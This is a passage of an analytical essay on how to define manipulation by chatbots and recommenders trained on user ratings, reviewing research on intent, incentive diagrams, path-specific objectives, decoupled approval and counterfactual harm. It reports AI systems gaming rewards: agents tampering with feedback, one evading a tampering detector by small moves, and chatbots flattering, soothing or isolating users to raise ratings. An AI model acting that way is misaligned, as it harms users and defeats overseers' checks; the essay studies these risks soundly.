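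A third trial went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, this result means GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed to the model what the text was, or may have shifted its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. With a language model, the way to guarantee an outcome is to write it into the prompt, and the added words can affect the response in other ways. If the patient writes that she has already calmed down, for example, any sensible adviser will reply differently, whatever the first reply was meant to achieve.

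Results from a video game called CoinRun suggest a deeper problem for the twins. Researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they later placed the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran to the end. By the behavioural test, the program had not been running there just to get the coin, even though training had rewarded it for getting the coin. Similarly, a chatbot that was rewarded in training for soothing frightened people may have learned only to soothe them. It would then soothe them even if it were promised the thumbs-up in advance. By the test, the chatbot would have no intent to earn the rating, even though it soothes people only because raters rewarded it for doing so.

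Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer a more direct way to identify intent. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked it to write down its internal reasoning. It wrote that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user had. Its behaviour matched its stated plan, which is better evidence than either alone. But Ward and colleagues had given it the goal and told it to reason about it. A system that acquired a habit in training has no such instruction to repeat. The patient's chatbot might write "she is frightened, so I should reassure her", but a kind nurse could write the same. Researchers who read the reasoning of models trained on simulated ratings face the same difficulty whenever a model does not mention the rating.

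A model can choose its words without writing out everything that influenced the choice, so the absence of a written plan does not show that it had no plan. Ashton quotes an English judge who reminded a jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off", but thinks intent might be easier to find in an algorithm than in a defendant, because one can look inside an algorithm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues are more cautious, because a language model's picture of the world is implicit in its workings and they consider the tools for extracting it promising but preliminary.

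### Requiring intent, or doing without it

A definition of manipulation that requires intent excludes behavior that training produced without any plan, however harmful. Suppose a chatbot has learned to feed the widower's grief because grieving people rated such replies highly. If it represents neither his grief nor the rating as a goal, it has not manipulated him under this definition. Developers would also find the definition hard to use, because they would have to train against intent without any agreement on how to measure it or how much is too much.

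A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent can include accidents. Carroll, Chan and colleagues consider the strictest such definition, which covers behaviour that is covert, harmful and rewarded in training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out varied actions, and one of them may meet all three conditions by chance. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think it would be too lax to call that manipulation, because the system does not do it consistently. But training can soon turn a chance reply that earns a high rating into a habit, and the system might still not plan anything. Consistent behaviour is much easier to observe than planning, but it doesn't prove that the system has a plan.

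Human cases suggest that a definition of manipulation shouldn't require planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty and seem meant to, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Small children manipulate their parents before they can form elaborate plans. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator needs only to aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how, and may be unaware of having that aim. But Joan and the children have motives, so someone who thinks that a language model has none can accept all these examples and still deny that it manipulates.

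The encyclopedia's March 2026 revision discusses an algorithm that tries out different content and notifications and keeps whatever increases a chosen behaviour. It may end up using a tactic that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen it. One response is that manipulation never required a state of mind. Another is that it does, so the algorithm does not manipulate anyone. Some philosophers compromise by saying that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". That gives the influence a name, but someone deciding whether to allow it still needs to know whether it is illegitimate for the same reasons as manipulation by a person.

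We can also attribute manipulation to a designer who took too little care to prevent it. This fits user-feedback training fairly well, because developers choose the signal and can foresee some of what it will reward. Carroll, Chan and colleagues likewise insist that designers remain responsible even when we speak of a system's intent. However, a designer's carelessness applies to everything the system does, so we can use it to assign blame for a manipulative reply but not to identify which replies are manipulative.

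### Indifference

Klenk tries to preserve what is right about intent-based definitions while requiring less intent. On this view, influence is manipulative if the influencer aims for it to be effective and does not choose the means in order to reveal reasons to the person. The manipulator need not want anyone to make a mistake. A fraudster who texts a parent while posing as their distressed child would use any method that worked, and lies because lying works. A website owner may let software test several designs and automatically install the one that sells most. If the winning design makes it exhausting to cancel a subscription, the owner has acted manipulatively without meaning to trick anybody.

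Klenk also offers a reading that replaces the system's aim with the function of the means it uses. The function of a "watch next video" prompt is to keep people watching, and the prompt is manipulative in so far as its function is not to reveal reasons to them. This reading handles accidents well, because a reply that a system produces once by chance has no such function, but acquires one when training selects replies of that kind for their effect. It also separates the twins from most of their originals, since only the twins' wording results from its effect on raters.

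This definition may count far too much as manipulation. In 2024 Klenk described chatbots that optimise for effective influence on users as a possible future use. Meta's test with predicted hearts came close to this, since it selected replies by the reaction they were predicted to get. Ratings partly shape every reply from a system trained in this way, including one that fixes a spreadsheet formula. Klenk admits that the definition might make all generative AI manipulative, in which case it would not help distinguish legitimate uses from illegitimate ones.

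A defender can reply that the explanation should include which features of an answer the raters were responding to. They gave the spreadsheet answer a thumbs-up because the formula worked, so training that selected for ratings also selected for working formulas. This defense seems right, but it makes the verdict depend on who the raters were. If they rewarded the vaccine answer because its evidence was good, then the evidence helps explain why the system gives that answer, and the twin starts to look acceptable. But the twin would endorse the myth if its raters rewarded agreement. Such a system responds to reasons only as long as its raters do, and one can reasonably doubt whether that is enough.

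As a practical check, Klenk suggests comparing the reply with what the system would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons, and treating a discrepancy as a sign of indifference. The patient's case shows no discrepancy, because her twin says exactly what an honest adviser would. The check therefore has to cover other patients, including some whose lumps are probably malignant, and, for the writer, bad drafts. If a system soothes and praises regardless, its replies will then differ from an honest adviser's. A tester can therefore find indifference in a pattern of replies even though no single transcript shows it, but only if the tester knows what an honest adviser would have said in each case.

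This proviso is hardest to meet in the widower's case. A friend who sits with him in the evening is not trying to reveal reasons to him, and neither is the original chatbot, which comforts him because comfort is good for him. Read strictly, the indifference view counts both as manipulators, along with the applicant who dresses up for an interview, whom Klenk does not regard as one. Klenk accepts that the ideal to which manipulators are indifferent needs to be spelled out further. If it includes the person's good as well as their reasons, the friend and the original chatbot are not manipulators, but the twin still is. Applying that ideal, however, requires someone to decide what is good for a man who talks to a chatbot every night.

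## Definitions by incentive: whether changing the rater raises the reward

A definition by incentive depends on whether the system could raise its reward by changing the person rating it. The answer is determined by the training set-up and what raters respond to. Developers can often work it out with a diagram before they train anything, and can try to change the set-up if they dislike the result. A definition based on intent is harder to apply, because finding out what a language model intends requires knowing what it values or watching how its behaviour changes.

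### The path from reply to reward

A causal influence diagram represents a decision and its effects. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for the reward, and circles for other relevant factors. Each arrow points from a cause to something it directly affects, and arrows into the square show what the system knows when it decides. For the patient awaiting her biopsy result, the square is the reply and the diamond is her rating. One arrow runs from the reply to her fear, and another from her fear to the rating. A third runs directly from the reply to the rating, because she also cares whether the reply is clear.

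Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Suppose the system already has a strategy that earns the highest possible reward. We keep that strategy's reply but change its effect on the patient's fear, which we set to the level that some other reply *d*, perhaps a blunt one, would have produced. If her expected rating changes, the system has an instrumental control incentive on her fear. In symbols, the incentive exists if, for every optimal strategy,

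*E*[*U*<sub>*X*(*d*)</sub>] ≠ *E*[*U*],

where *U* is the reward, *X* is the variable in question, and *U*<sub>*X*(*d*)</sub> is the reward when *X* alone takes the value it would have had under *d*. Both expectations allow for what the system knows when it decides.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an incentive on a variable exactly when one can follow the arrows from the decision to that variable and on to the reward. Without such a path, no set of numbers attached to the diagram can produce an incentive. A path makes an incentive possible, but the actual numbers may not produce one. For example, a user who cares only whether a spreadsheet formula works might give the same rating in any mood, which would leave the system no incentive to change that mood. The rule also excludes variables that the system can't affect, even if controlling them would be useful. A news recommender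 would get more clicks if its users had always held predictable opinions, but it can change only the opinions they hold after reading a post it chose.

Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that people have to read a reply before they can rate it, so even in a single-message conversation, the reply can affect its rating by changing what the rater thinks. The paper adds that some familiar safeguards don't prevent this. Giving the rater an AI helper that points out mistakes and warns of manipulation may make the rater harder to fool, but the rating still depends on what the rater thinks after reading, and the system also gains an incentive to deceive the helper. Tools that let the rater inspect the model's internal workings have the same drawback.

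The rule doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. A companion chatbot and a spreadsheet assistant may have the same diagram, even though the rater's mood accounts for most of the chatbot's rating and hardly any of the spreadsheet assistant's. The rule also doesn't cover side effects. If the widower stops seeing his friends because of the chatbot, but this doesn't affect his ratings, then under the rule the chatbot has no incentive to influence his friendships, however badly they suffer.

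### Having an incentive and acting on it

Krueger and colleagues distinguish having an incentive from acting on it. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise performance, and revealed if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

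In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program had to predict two random numbers, and the best prediction for both was zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them immediately reduced accuracy but made the other number easier to predict afterwards. Under ordinary training, the programs did not act on this incentive. When the researchers instead trained many copies side by side and periodically replaced the worst with the best, the programs could learn to make the bad prediction, even though success was measured in the same way. Developers make a similar selection by hand when they try several versions of a chatbot on live users and keep the one with the best ratings. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suspect that repeated retraining and tuning could push recommender systems towards manipulation in this way, even when each round of training optimizes only for short-term results.

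Carroll, Chan and colleagues also point out that manipulation does not require an incentive. A model with random settings could produce manipulative text by chance. More realistically, a model can learn manipulative habits by imitating novels and web pages, before anyone has rated it.

Recent tests of frontier models show that a model's response to an incentive also depends on how the incentive enters the task. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares tasks in which the incentive is part of the structure, such as a committee vote that the model can win or lose, with tasks in which the prompt merely states one. Models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro changed their behaviour in response to structural incentives in bargaining and committee tasks. In an inbox-sorting task, a merely stated incentive had no effect, as the researchers had predicted. These incentives were part of the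 test, not the models' training, so the results are only indirect evidence about ratings. Still, they are a reason not to test for manipulation simply by telling a model that it will get a thumbs-up.

It is also hard to tell from an incentive what means a system will use. Ward and colleagues prove that the rule about paths applies to intention as they define it, so a system can intend only outcomes on a path from its decision to its reward. But the diagram for their video recommender is the same whether the recommender takes the helpful or the addictive course. Incentives are therefore more useful for identifying a risk of manipulation than for deciding whether a system has manipulated someone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues expect much of the manipulation that systems learn in practice to come from training incentives. Changing those incentives could stop a system from settling on manipulation,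 however we define it.

### Delicate states

The obvious way to change the incentive is to write a better reward, one that pays for good changes in people and penalises bad ones. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, doubt that anyone can do this for something like a person's preferences. They propose to remove the incentive to control such things altogether, and they call them delicate states. A delicate state has two properties:

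- It is subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for it. People may not agree on which political views are better, for example, or may think it wrong for a developer to rank them.
- It is manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm.

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that undirected influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others influence them in many directions. They do not know how to prove that a state is stable, although a single example can prove that it isn't.

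Their method, a path-specific objective, calculates the reward as if the system's action had not affected the delicate state. In the earlier notation, ordinary training scores a reply *a* by *R*<sub>θ′</sub>(*a*), where θ′ is the rater's state of mind after reading it. The path-specific objective replaces θ′ with a baseline, written θ̄:

1. The developer chooses a default, such as a neutral reply.
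2. The developer estimates θ̄, the rater's state of mind after that default.
3. Training scores each candidate reply by *R*<sub>θ̄</sub>(*a*), the rating it would get from someone in that state.

Farquhar and colleagues say the best way to estimate θ̄ is to simulate what would happen under a trustworthy default policy. Developers can also use a rule for how the state usually changes, or keep the state as it was at the start. In each case, θ̄ must not depend on the reply they are scoring, or the AI will again have an incentive to change the rater. When an interaction lasts more than one step, experiments alone cannot determine the effects the method needs, so developers have to rely on simulation or further assumptions. They also have to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard with moods and beliefs.

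In one example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. By the time the agent gets there on the long path, the ice cream is worth only 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. A standard agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate rewards as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. They regard the lower score as correct because the reward never included everything they cared about.

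But the modified agent doesn't protect the person either. When Farquhar and colleagues gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which was now clear. Ward, Everitt and colleagues contrast this approach with impact measures, which penalise a system for changing people. They write that "impact measures try not to influence, while path-specific objectives don't try to influence." A recommender under an impact measure may do best by stopping its users from developing new interests. A chatbot that lost reward whenever the patient's mood departed from its baseline could earn more by keeping her frightened.

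Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and those who got good recommendations came back more often. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may legitimately win loyalty by being good. Over 100 runs, all three ways of setting the baseline slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, without much loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they repeatedly showed people the same topics.

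The simulation made preferences unstable by design, so we can't use it to estimate how fast real tastes drift. But it shows that removing a system's incentive to change people may not stop it from changing them. Similarly, a chatbot with no incentive to make the widower dependent on it could still do so by being good company every evening.

### Decoupled approval and frozen preferences

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier proposals are special cases of this method. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (RL is short for reinforcement learning), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start from a problem very close to user-feedback training. A personal assistant that maximises its user's satisfaction may learn to turn the user into someone who gives high ratings. In decoupled approval, the system takes one action but asks for feedback on another, picked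 independently from the same strategy, and learns only from that feedback. If the action it took has distorted the feedback by some amount *c*, then *c* is on average the same for every action it might ask about. Adding the same amount to every score does not change which action scores best, so tampering earns no advantage.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a three-dimensional game in which an agent collects apples. The game stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. An agent trained in the standard way tampered with the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected few apples. The better of two decoupled versions tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent that had never gained by moving the blocks because its training feedback was out of reach. Penalising tampering worked badly. Their detector reliably recognised the standard agent's tampering,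 but the agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

The proof assumes that a distortion raises the feedback on all actions equally. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the feedback on themselves in particular. A chatbot's replies can easily be of this kind. Suppose the chatbot sends the patient a blunt reply and asks her to rate a soothing one. She has to read the soothing reply to rate it, and it soothes her just as well as if the chatbot had sent it. Decoupling doesn't prevent this, because it protects against actions that affect their ratings by being carried out, and the soothing reply affects its rating when she reads it.

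Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, rather than for real clicks. The model stays fixed, so changing the user no longer raises the reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, this holds the delicate state at its starting value. It works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked before any posts changed their opinions. Everitt and colleagues propose training the model on the clicks each post would get if the user saw it alone.

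The reward model that Meta trained on users' hearts looks like a frozen preference model of this kind. No user read the chatbot's replies while it trained, so a diagram of that training has no person between the reply and the reward, and by the rule there is no incentive to change anybody's mood. But the reward model had learned from people who gave hearts after reading replies. If cheerful replies got hearts by cheering people up, the model would predict hearts for cheerful replies, and the chatbot would learn to be cheerful. Showing people each reply on its own would not prevent this, because the reply has already affected them by the time they rate it. Whether we find an incentive therefore depends on whether the diagram includes the people whose ratings trained the reward model or only the final stage of training. Carroll, Chan and colleagues warn that what a diagram should contain is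 often ambiguous.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They try to make a reward model rely on features that cause people's judgements, not on features that merely accompany them. This should help with accidental patterns. But the patient's relief does cause her thumbs-up, so a method that keeps the causes of ratings would keep it.

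### Freezing a mood

To see what freezing a mood would do, suppose a chatbot can give either of two replies, and the rating is the reply's quality plus its effect on the user's mood.

| | Quality | Effect on mood | Ordinary rating | Rating with mood frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Reply B | 5 | +2 | 7 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours B by 7 to 6, but training with the user's mood frozen favours A by 6 to 5. Freezing a good mood or a bad one gives the same ranking in this example, because mood adds the same amount to both scores. If the user asked how to fix a formula and B won only because it opened with a compliment, freezing the mood gives the better result.

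Now suppose the user asked to be comforted. Training still picks A, because it gives B no credit for improving the user's mood, even though that was the whole point of the request. We could count comfort as part of B's quality when the user has asked for it, so that B scores 7 again. But then we would need a rule for when a better mood counts and how much, and we treated mood as delicate because we could not write such a rule. We could instead stop treating mood as delicate for users who want comfort, but training would then reward anything that makes them feel better, including flattery and false good news.

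### The mathematics tutor

According to Carroll, Chan and colleagues, some researchers would classify all intentional influence as manipulation, whether or not it does harm. The objection is that this definition is far too broad. For example, it would cover their exercise-ordering software, which is in effect a mathematics tutor. The software's reward depends on what students come to believe, so it has an instrumental control incentive on their beliefs, and it would be useless if it did not act on that incentive. If students' beliefs were held fixed, every order of exercises would get the same score, because no student would have learned anything, and training would have no differences in score to learn from. Students can also ask for this influence, as people do when they sign up for a course.

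Developers could respond by choosing which states count as delicate. The tutor, for example, could be allowed to change what its students know about fractions, but not how much they crave its praise. Farquhar and colleagues made this kind of choice when they protected preferences but not loyalty, and they call it "a complicated ethical decision". But the definition was supposed to settle nearly the same question. Developers now have to decide which parts of a person a system may try to change, and people who disagree about which influence is legitimate will often disagree about this too. They might disagree about beliefs about vaccines, for example, which concern medical fact but in some places are also part of people's politics.

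Choosing states also fails to distinguish between ways of changing them. Once the tutor may change beliefs about fractions, it has an incentive to use any method that raises the score, including drilling students in tricks for the test. To reward explanation but not drilling, we would need to draw separate paths in the diagram for beliefs that students gain by understanding and beliefs that they gain in other ways. Drawing those paths takes us back to definitions by method. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to "carve up reality" into the variables of a diagram.

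Carroll, Foote and colleagues set out eight objectives for dealing with people who change, and these lead to different incentives to influence them. We can work out mathematically what each objective would encourage, but someone still has to choose one. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that treating a person's state of mind as one more part of the world, and writing a single reward for everything, does little to settle that choice. People may have strong preferences about what they should do when they are in a state of mind they are not in now, and a reward that simply follows their present state ignores these.

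### The four cases

Whether this account separates the patient's chatbot from its twin depends on how the original learned to reply. The twin learned from the patient's ratings, which it could raise by changing how afraid she was. If the original learned from doctors who scored its accuracy, changing her fear would not raise its reward, and only the twin's influence would be illegitimate. But if its developers rewarded it for helping patients sleep, its reward would depend on her fear just as much as the twin's does. Under a strict incentive definition, both chatbots' influence would then be illegitimate, along with the tutor's. We could permit the incentive because sleep is good for her, but then legitimacy would depend on what is good for her rather than on the incentive.

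The claim that the writer's draft has promise is partly self-fulfilling, because encouragement can keep him working on it. If we treat his motivation as delicate and freeze it at its starting level, training scores the claim as if he were still about to give up, in which case the draft has much less promise. Honest encouragement then loses the credit for what it would achieve. If we leave his motivation unfrozen, indiscriminate praise gets credit for the same effect.

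Freezing beliefs at their baseline backfires for the woman who believes that vaccines cause autism. She rates the correction highly because it has changed her mind. With her beliefs frozen, training would instead use the rating she would have given while still believing the myth, and she would probably have preferred to hear that she was right. So a method meant to remove the incentive to manipulate her would train the chatbot to agree with her. A neutral default reply would not help, since it would leave the belief in place. Developers could have experts judge the reply, but then her ratings would no longer be the target. Or they could decide that false medical beliefs are not delicate, but that would give the system an incentive to correct her by whatever means work.

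If the widower rates the chatbot more highly when he has nobody else to talk to, and training counts his later ratings as well as tonight's, then training creates an incentive to isolate him. Treating his friendships as delicate would remove that incentive without reducing the comfort he gets. Treating his loneliness as delicate would also remove the reward for comforting him, and comfort is what he comes back for. Even with both protected, he might still lose touch with his friends because the chatbot is available every night and they aren't.

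## Definitions by harm: worse than what, and in whose judgement

Most people would let the mathematics tutor act on its incentive to change what students believe, because they expect the students to end up better off. This suggests defining manipulation as influence that harms the rater. Anyone using this definition could ignore how a reply works, what the system intended and what its training rewarded. But harm means being worse off than one would otherwise have been, so the definition needs a baseline. It also needs someone to judge which outcome is worse, and the obvious judge is the rater, whom the system has just influenced.

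### Counterfactual harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the most widely accepted philosophical account of harm into a formula. An act harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. Let *U* be how well off she is after the act, and *U*<sub>0</sub> how well off she would have been under some default, such as no act at all. Then

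expected harm = *E*[max(0, *U*<sub>0</sub> − *U*)],

expected benefit = *E*[max(0, *U* − *U*<sub>0</sub>)].

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of the people who go untreated. A mild treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A harsh treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. The mild treatment harms nobody, but half of the patients whom the harsh one kills would have lived without it. By their formulas, the mild treatment has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while the harsh one has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. They prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in the average outcome, so a system that maximises the average has no reason to prefer the mild treatment. They suggest subtracting a penalty of λ times the harm from the average, which makes the mild treatment score higher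 for any positive λ.

Ratings can hide harm in the same way. Suppose half of all bereaved users would recover within a year on their own. One chatbot gets 60% of its users to recover and makes no difference to the rest, while a rival gets 80% to recover and keeps the other 20% grieving. A survey after a year would find that 80% had recovered with either chatbot, although some of the rival's users who were still grieving would have recovered without it. Outcomes alone cannot reveal this harm, because we cannot observe the same person both with and without the chatbot. Detecting it requires a causal model of how the chatbot affects people.

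### Three baselines

Richens and colleagues let the default vary with the question. They would compare a drug with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard practice. For a chatbot, the choice of default can change whether it counts as harmful. Suppose the widower's wellbeing, on a scale of ten, was 3 when he started using his chatbot and is 5 six months later. He would have reached 6 without it, because his grief would have eased and friends would have called, but only 4 with a rival product.

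| Baseline | His wellbeing at the baseline | Verdict on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| His initial state | 3 | Benefit of 2 |
| His natural course without it | 6 | Harm of 1 |
| A rival chatbot | 4 | Benefit of 1 |

Comparing the user with his initial state assumes that he would otherwise have stayed as he was, so it attributes to the chatbot a recovery that would have happened anyway. Researchers who use the same baseline for beliefs or preferences treat any large change as suspect. Carroll, Chan and colleagues object that people change without being manipulated, and often for the better, as when a news service keeps them informed.

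Comparing a person with how he would have changed anyway avoids that mistake, but someone has to estimate that change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to do this for preferences. Their ideal baseline was how a user's preferences would develop if she could see and take in all the available content. Nobody can collect such data, so they used the way preferences change under random recommendations. They trust this natural drift not to be especially harmful, without claiming that it is the best way for people to change, and flag large departures from it for investigation.

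They tested the idea on simulated users who were more predictable, and therefore easier to engage, when they had certain preferences. A recommender that planned ahead to maximise engagement drove users towards those preferences. They then calculated what the same items would have been worth to the users if their preferences had never changed, or had changed only as they do under random recommendations. They also trained a second version of the recommender whose reward included these two values.

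| Recommender | Value to users as they became | Value to users as they started | Value to users after natural drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Engagement and both baselines | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second version gave up some engagement and chose items that had value on all three measures. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues designed the simulation to reward manipulating preferences. It therefore shows that their measure can detect such manipulation, but not how often real recommenders do it.

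Random recommendations are a rough substitute for having no recommender, but the idea transfers badly to chatbots because random replies would be gibberish. Without the chatbot, a person might instead phone a sister, spend an hour with a search engine or spend the evening alone. Natural change can also be bad. Left to herself, the woman who believes that vaccines cause autism might have become more convinced of it. A chatbot would then depart from her natural course by correcting her, but not by letting her become more convinced.

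A rival product is the easiest baseline for a company to measure, because the company can give different users different versions. But using this baseline assumes that the rival is acceptable. If every chatbot on the market makes people dependent, one that does so slightly less counts as beneficial. Conversely, if an excellent chatbot exists, one that does its users only a little good counts as harmful, though it would be more natural to say that it failed to benefit them as much as it could have.

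### Manipulation that leaves people better off

Some manipulation seems to do no harm by any of these baselines. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention organ donation forms, where changing the default greatly increases registrations because people tend to keep it. It is debatable whether this is manipulation. Barnhill's nurse, who flirts with a patient to get him to take his heart medicine, is a clearer case. If he takes it and lives ten years longer, the nurse has benefited him, so a definition that requires harm implies that the nurse did not manipulate him.

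A common reply is that manipulation harms people even when they gain from it, because it overrides their autonomy, their ability to direct their lives by their own reasoning. But if loss of autonomy is weighed against other effects, ten more years of life will usually outweigh it, and the nurse has still done the patient no harm on balance. The reply therefore works only if any loss of autonomy counts as harm, whatever the person gains. We would then have to explain why flirting overrides autonomy and a doctor's stern warning does not, which is the same difficulty that definitions by method face.

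Honest influence can also leave people worse off. The writer might be miserable for a year if the chatbot accurately tells him his draft is hopeless, and the woman who gives up the vaccine myth may lose friends who still believe it. Few people would say the chatbot had manipulated either of them. Harm is a good reason to worry about an influence, but people can be harmed without being manipulated, and it isn't obvious that all manipulation causes harm.

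### When the influence changes the judge

The figures for the widower's wellbeing depend on someone being able to measure it. We usually find out whether people are better off by asking them, but influence can change their answer. Alice, whose assistant soothed her back into eating fast food, would now say that it had helped. This also happens outside thought experiments. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which short conversations shifted people's moral judgements for 14 days. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system that satisfies preferences it has itself produced is moulding people and no longer serving them.

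Carroll, Foote and colleagues model the problem by extending the Markov decision process, the usual way to represent a system that learns from rewards. A Markov decision process consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores every step. The dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which the system's actions can change, and a separate reward function *R*<sub>θ</sub> for each θ. Any version of the person can therefore score any action, including one that affects them when they are in a different state of mind. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single way of behaving is best according to every version of the person that could come about.

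Bob's encounter with conspiracy theories is ambiguous in this sense. Besides his scores for exposure, −100 in his natural state and +100 once exposure has made him a conspiracy theorist, he also scores being left alone: +10 in his natural state and −100 as a conspiracy theorist. If the system leaves him alone, he stays in his natural state or returns to it. Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the scoring:

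| | Natural Bob scores every step | Conspiracy-theorist Bob scores every step | Bob scores each step as he is at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expose him each time | −300 | +300 | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
| Leave him alone | +30 | −300 | 10 + 10 + 10 = +30 |

Exposing Bob wins 100 to 30 if he scores each step as it happens, but it would have lost 0 to 20 over two steps.

Natural Bob could express his strong objection with a score low enough to prevent this, but the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the scores also assumes that a point from each Bob is worth the same, which some philosophers and economists dispute.

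Adding up momentary scores can even favour influence that no version of the person wants. In another example from Carroll, Foote and colleagues, a person scores being left alone at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, they score everything 20 points higher, so being left alone gets 25 and further influence gets 20. In both states they would rather be left alone. Yet influencing them twice and then stopping gives a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 over three steps, while never influencing them gives only 15. A chatbot could similarly raise its total score with compliments that put users in a generous mood, even if the users would always have preferred a plain answer.

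### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give a system when people can change. They find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, as they are then | It can pay to turn people into easier raters |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging everything | It ignores all earlier objections, so it gives influence a free hand |
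| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging everything | It can lock people in, or make them miserable in pursuit of an old goal |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on their natural course, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided that the system does not alter how they change | It rules out good influence and may permit little beyond inaction |
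| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | It can still reward influence that works at once, and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose, and the system may still push people away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person, each of whom must find the system at least as good as inaction | It may permit only inaction |

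Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots on people's judgements, resembles final reward, because people judge a reply in the state of mind it has produced. Flattery, an authoritative tone and missing information can all make that judgement more favourable. A single thumbs-up for a whole conversation works the same way over several turns. If users rate every turn, training is closer to real-time reward, because each rating reflects the user's state of mind at that turn. Final reward is the more permissive of the two. It favours exposing Bob to conspiracy theories even if there is only one step, because Bob scores the exposure after it has changed him.

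These correspondences are approximate. They assume, for example, that the system can work out the rater's state of mind from the conversation, and that people in the same state of mind react alike. Without such assumptions, training optimises an unstructured mixture of judgements by different people at different times. Carroll, Foote and colleagues see no reason to expect that mixture to balance those judgements correctly by chance.

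If the initial person judges, a system cannot raise its scores by changing what people approve of, but it may be rewarded for stopping them from changing. The developer of a therapy chatbot might learn what Charlie approves of when he first arrives, then train the chatbot to maximise that approval over many conversations. If Charlie arrives endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them by himself. Similarly, if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist and loses interest, the best strategy according to his initial judgement is to draw him back in. Updating the reward model from time to time may not help, because a person the system has kept in one state will keep asking for the same thing.

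Optimizing for people's initial reward can also push them away from their original preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it will not make him happy. A system that serves this ambition urges him to write. Once he lives as a poet he hates it, but the system keeps urging him to write because it still scores his life by the preferences he had before he tried it.

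### How far ahead the system plans

A system's planning horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up rewards. Researchers have disagreed about whether shortening it prevents undesirable influence, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues explain why it does so only sometimes.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, since a system with a one-step horizon cannot learn a strategy that takes ten steps. It also leaves more time for later rewards to make up for any reward lost while influencing the person. In Bob's case, exposure increases total reward over three steps but not over two. A general version of this result has been proved for simple cases with two cognitive states, where the person cannot return to the original state. If the person would give higher ratings on average after being influenced than the system could ever get from them before, then influence is the best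 strategy under real-time reward once the horizon is long enough.

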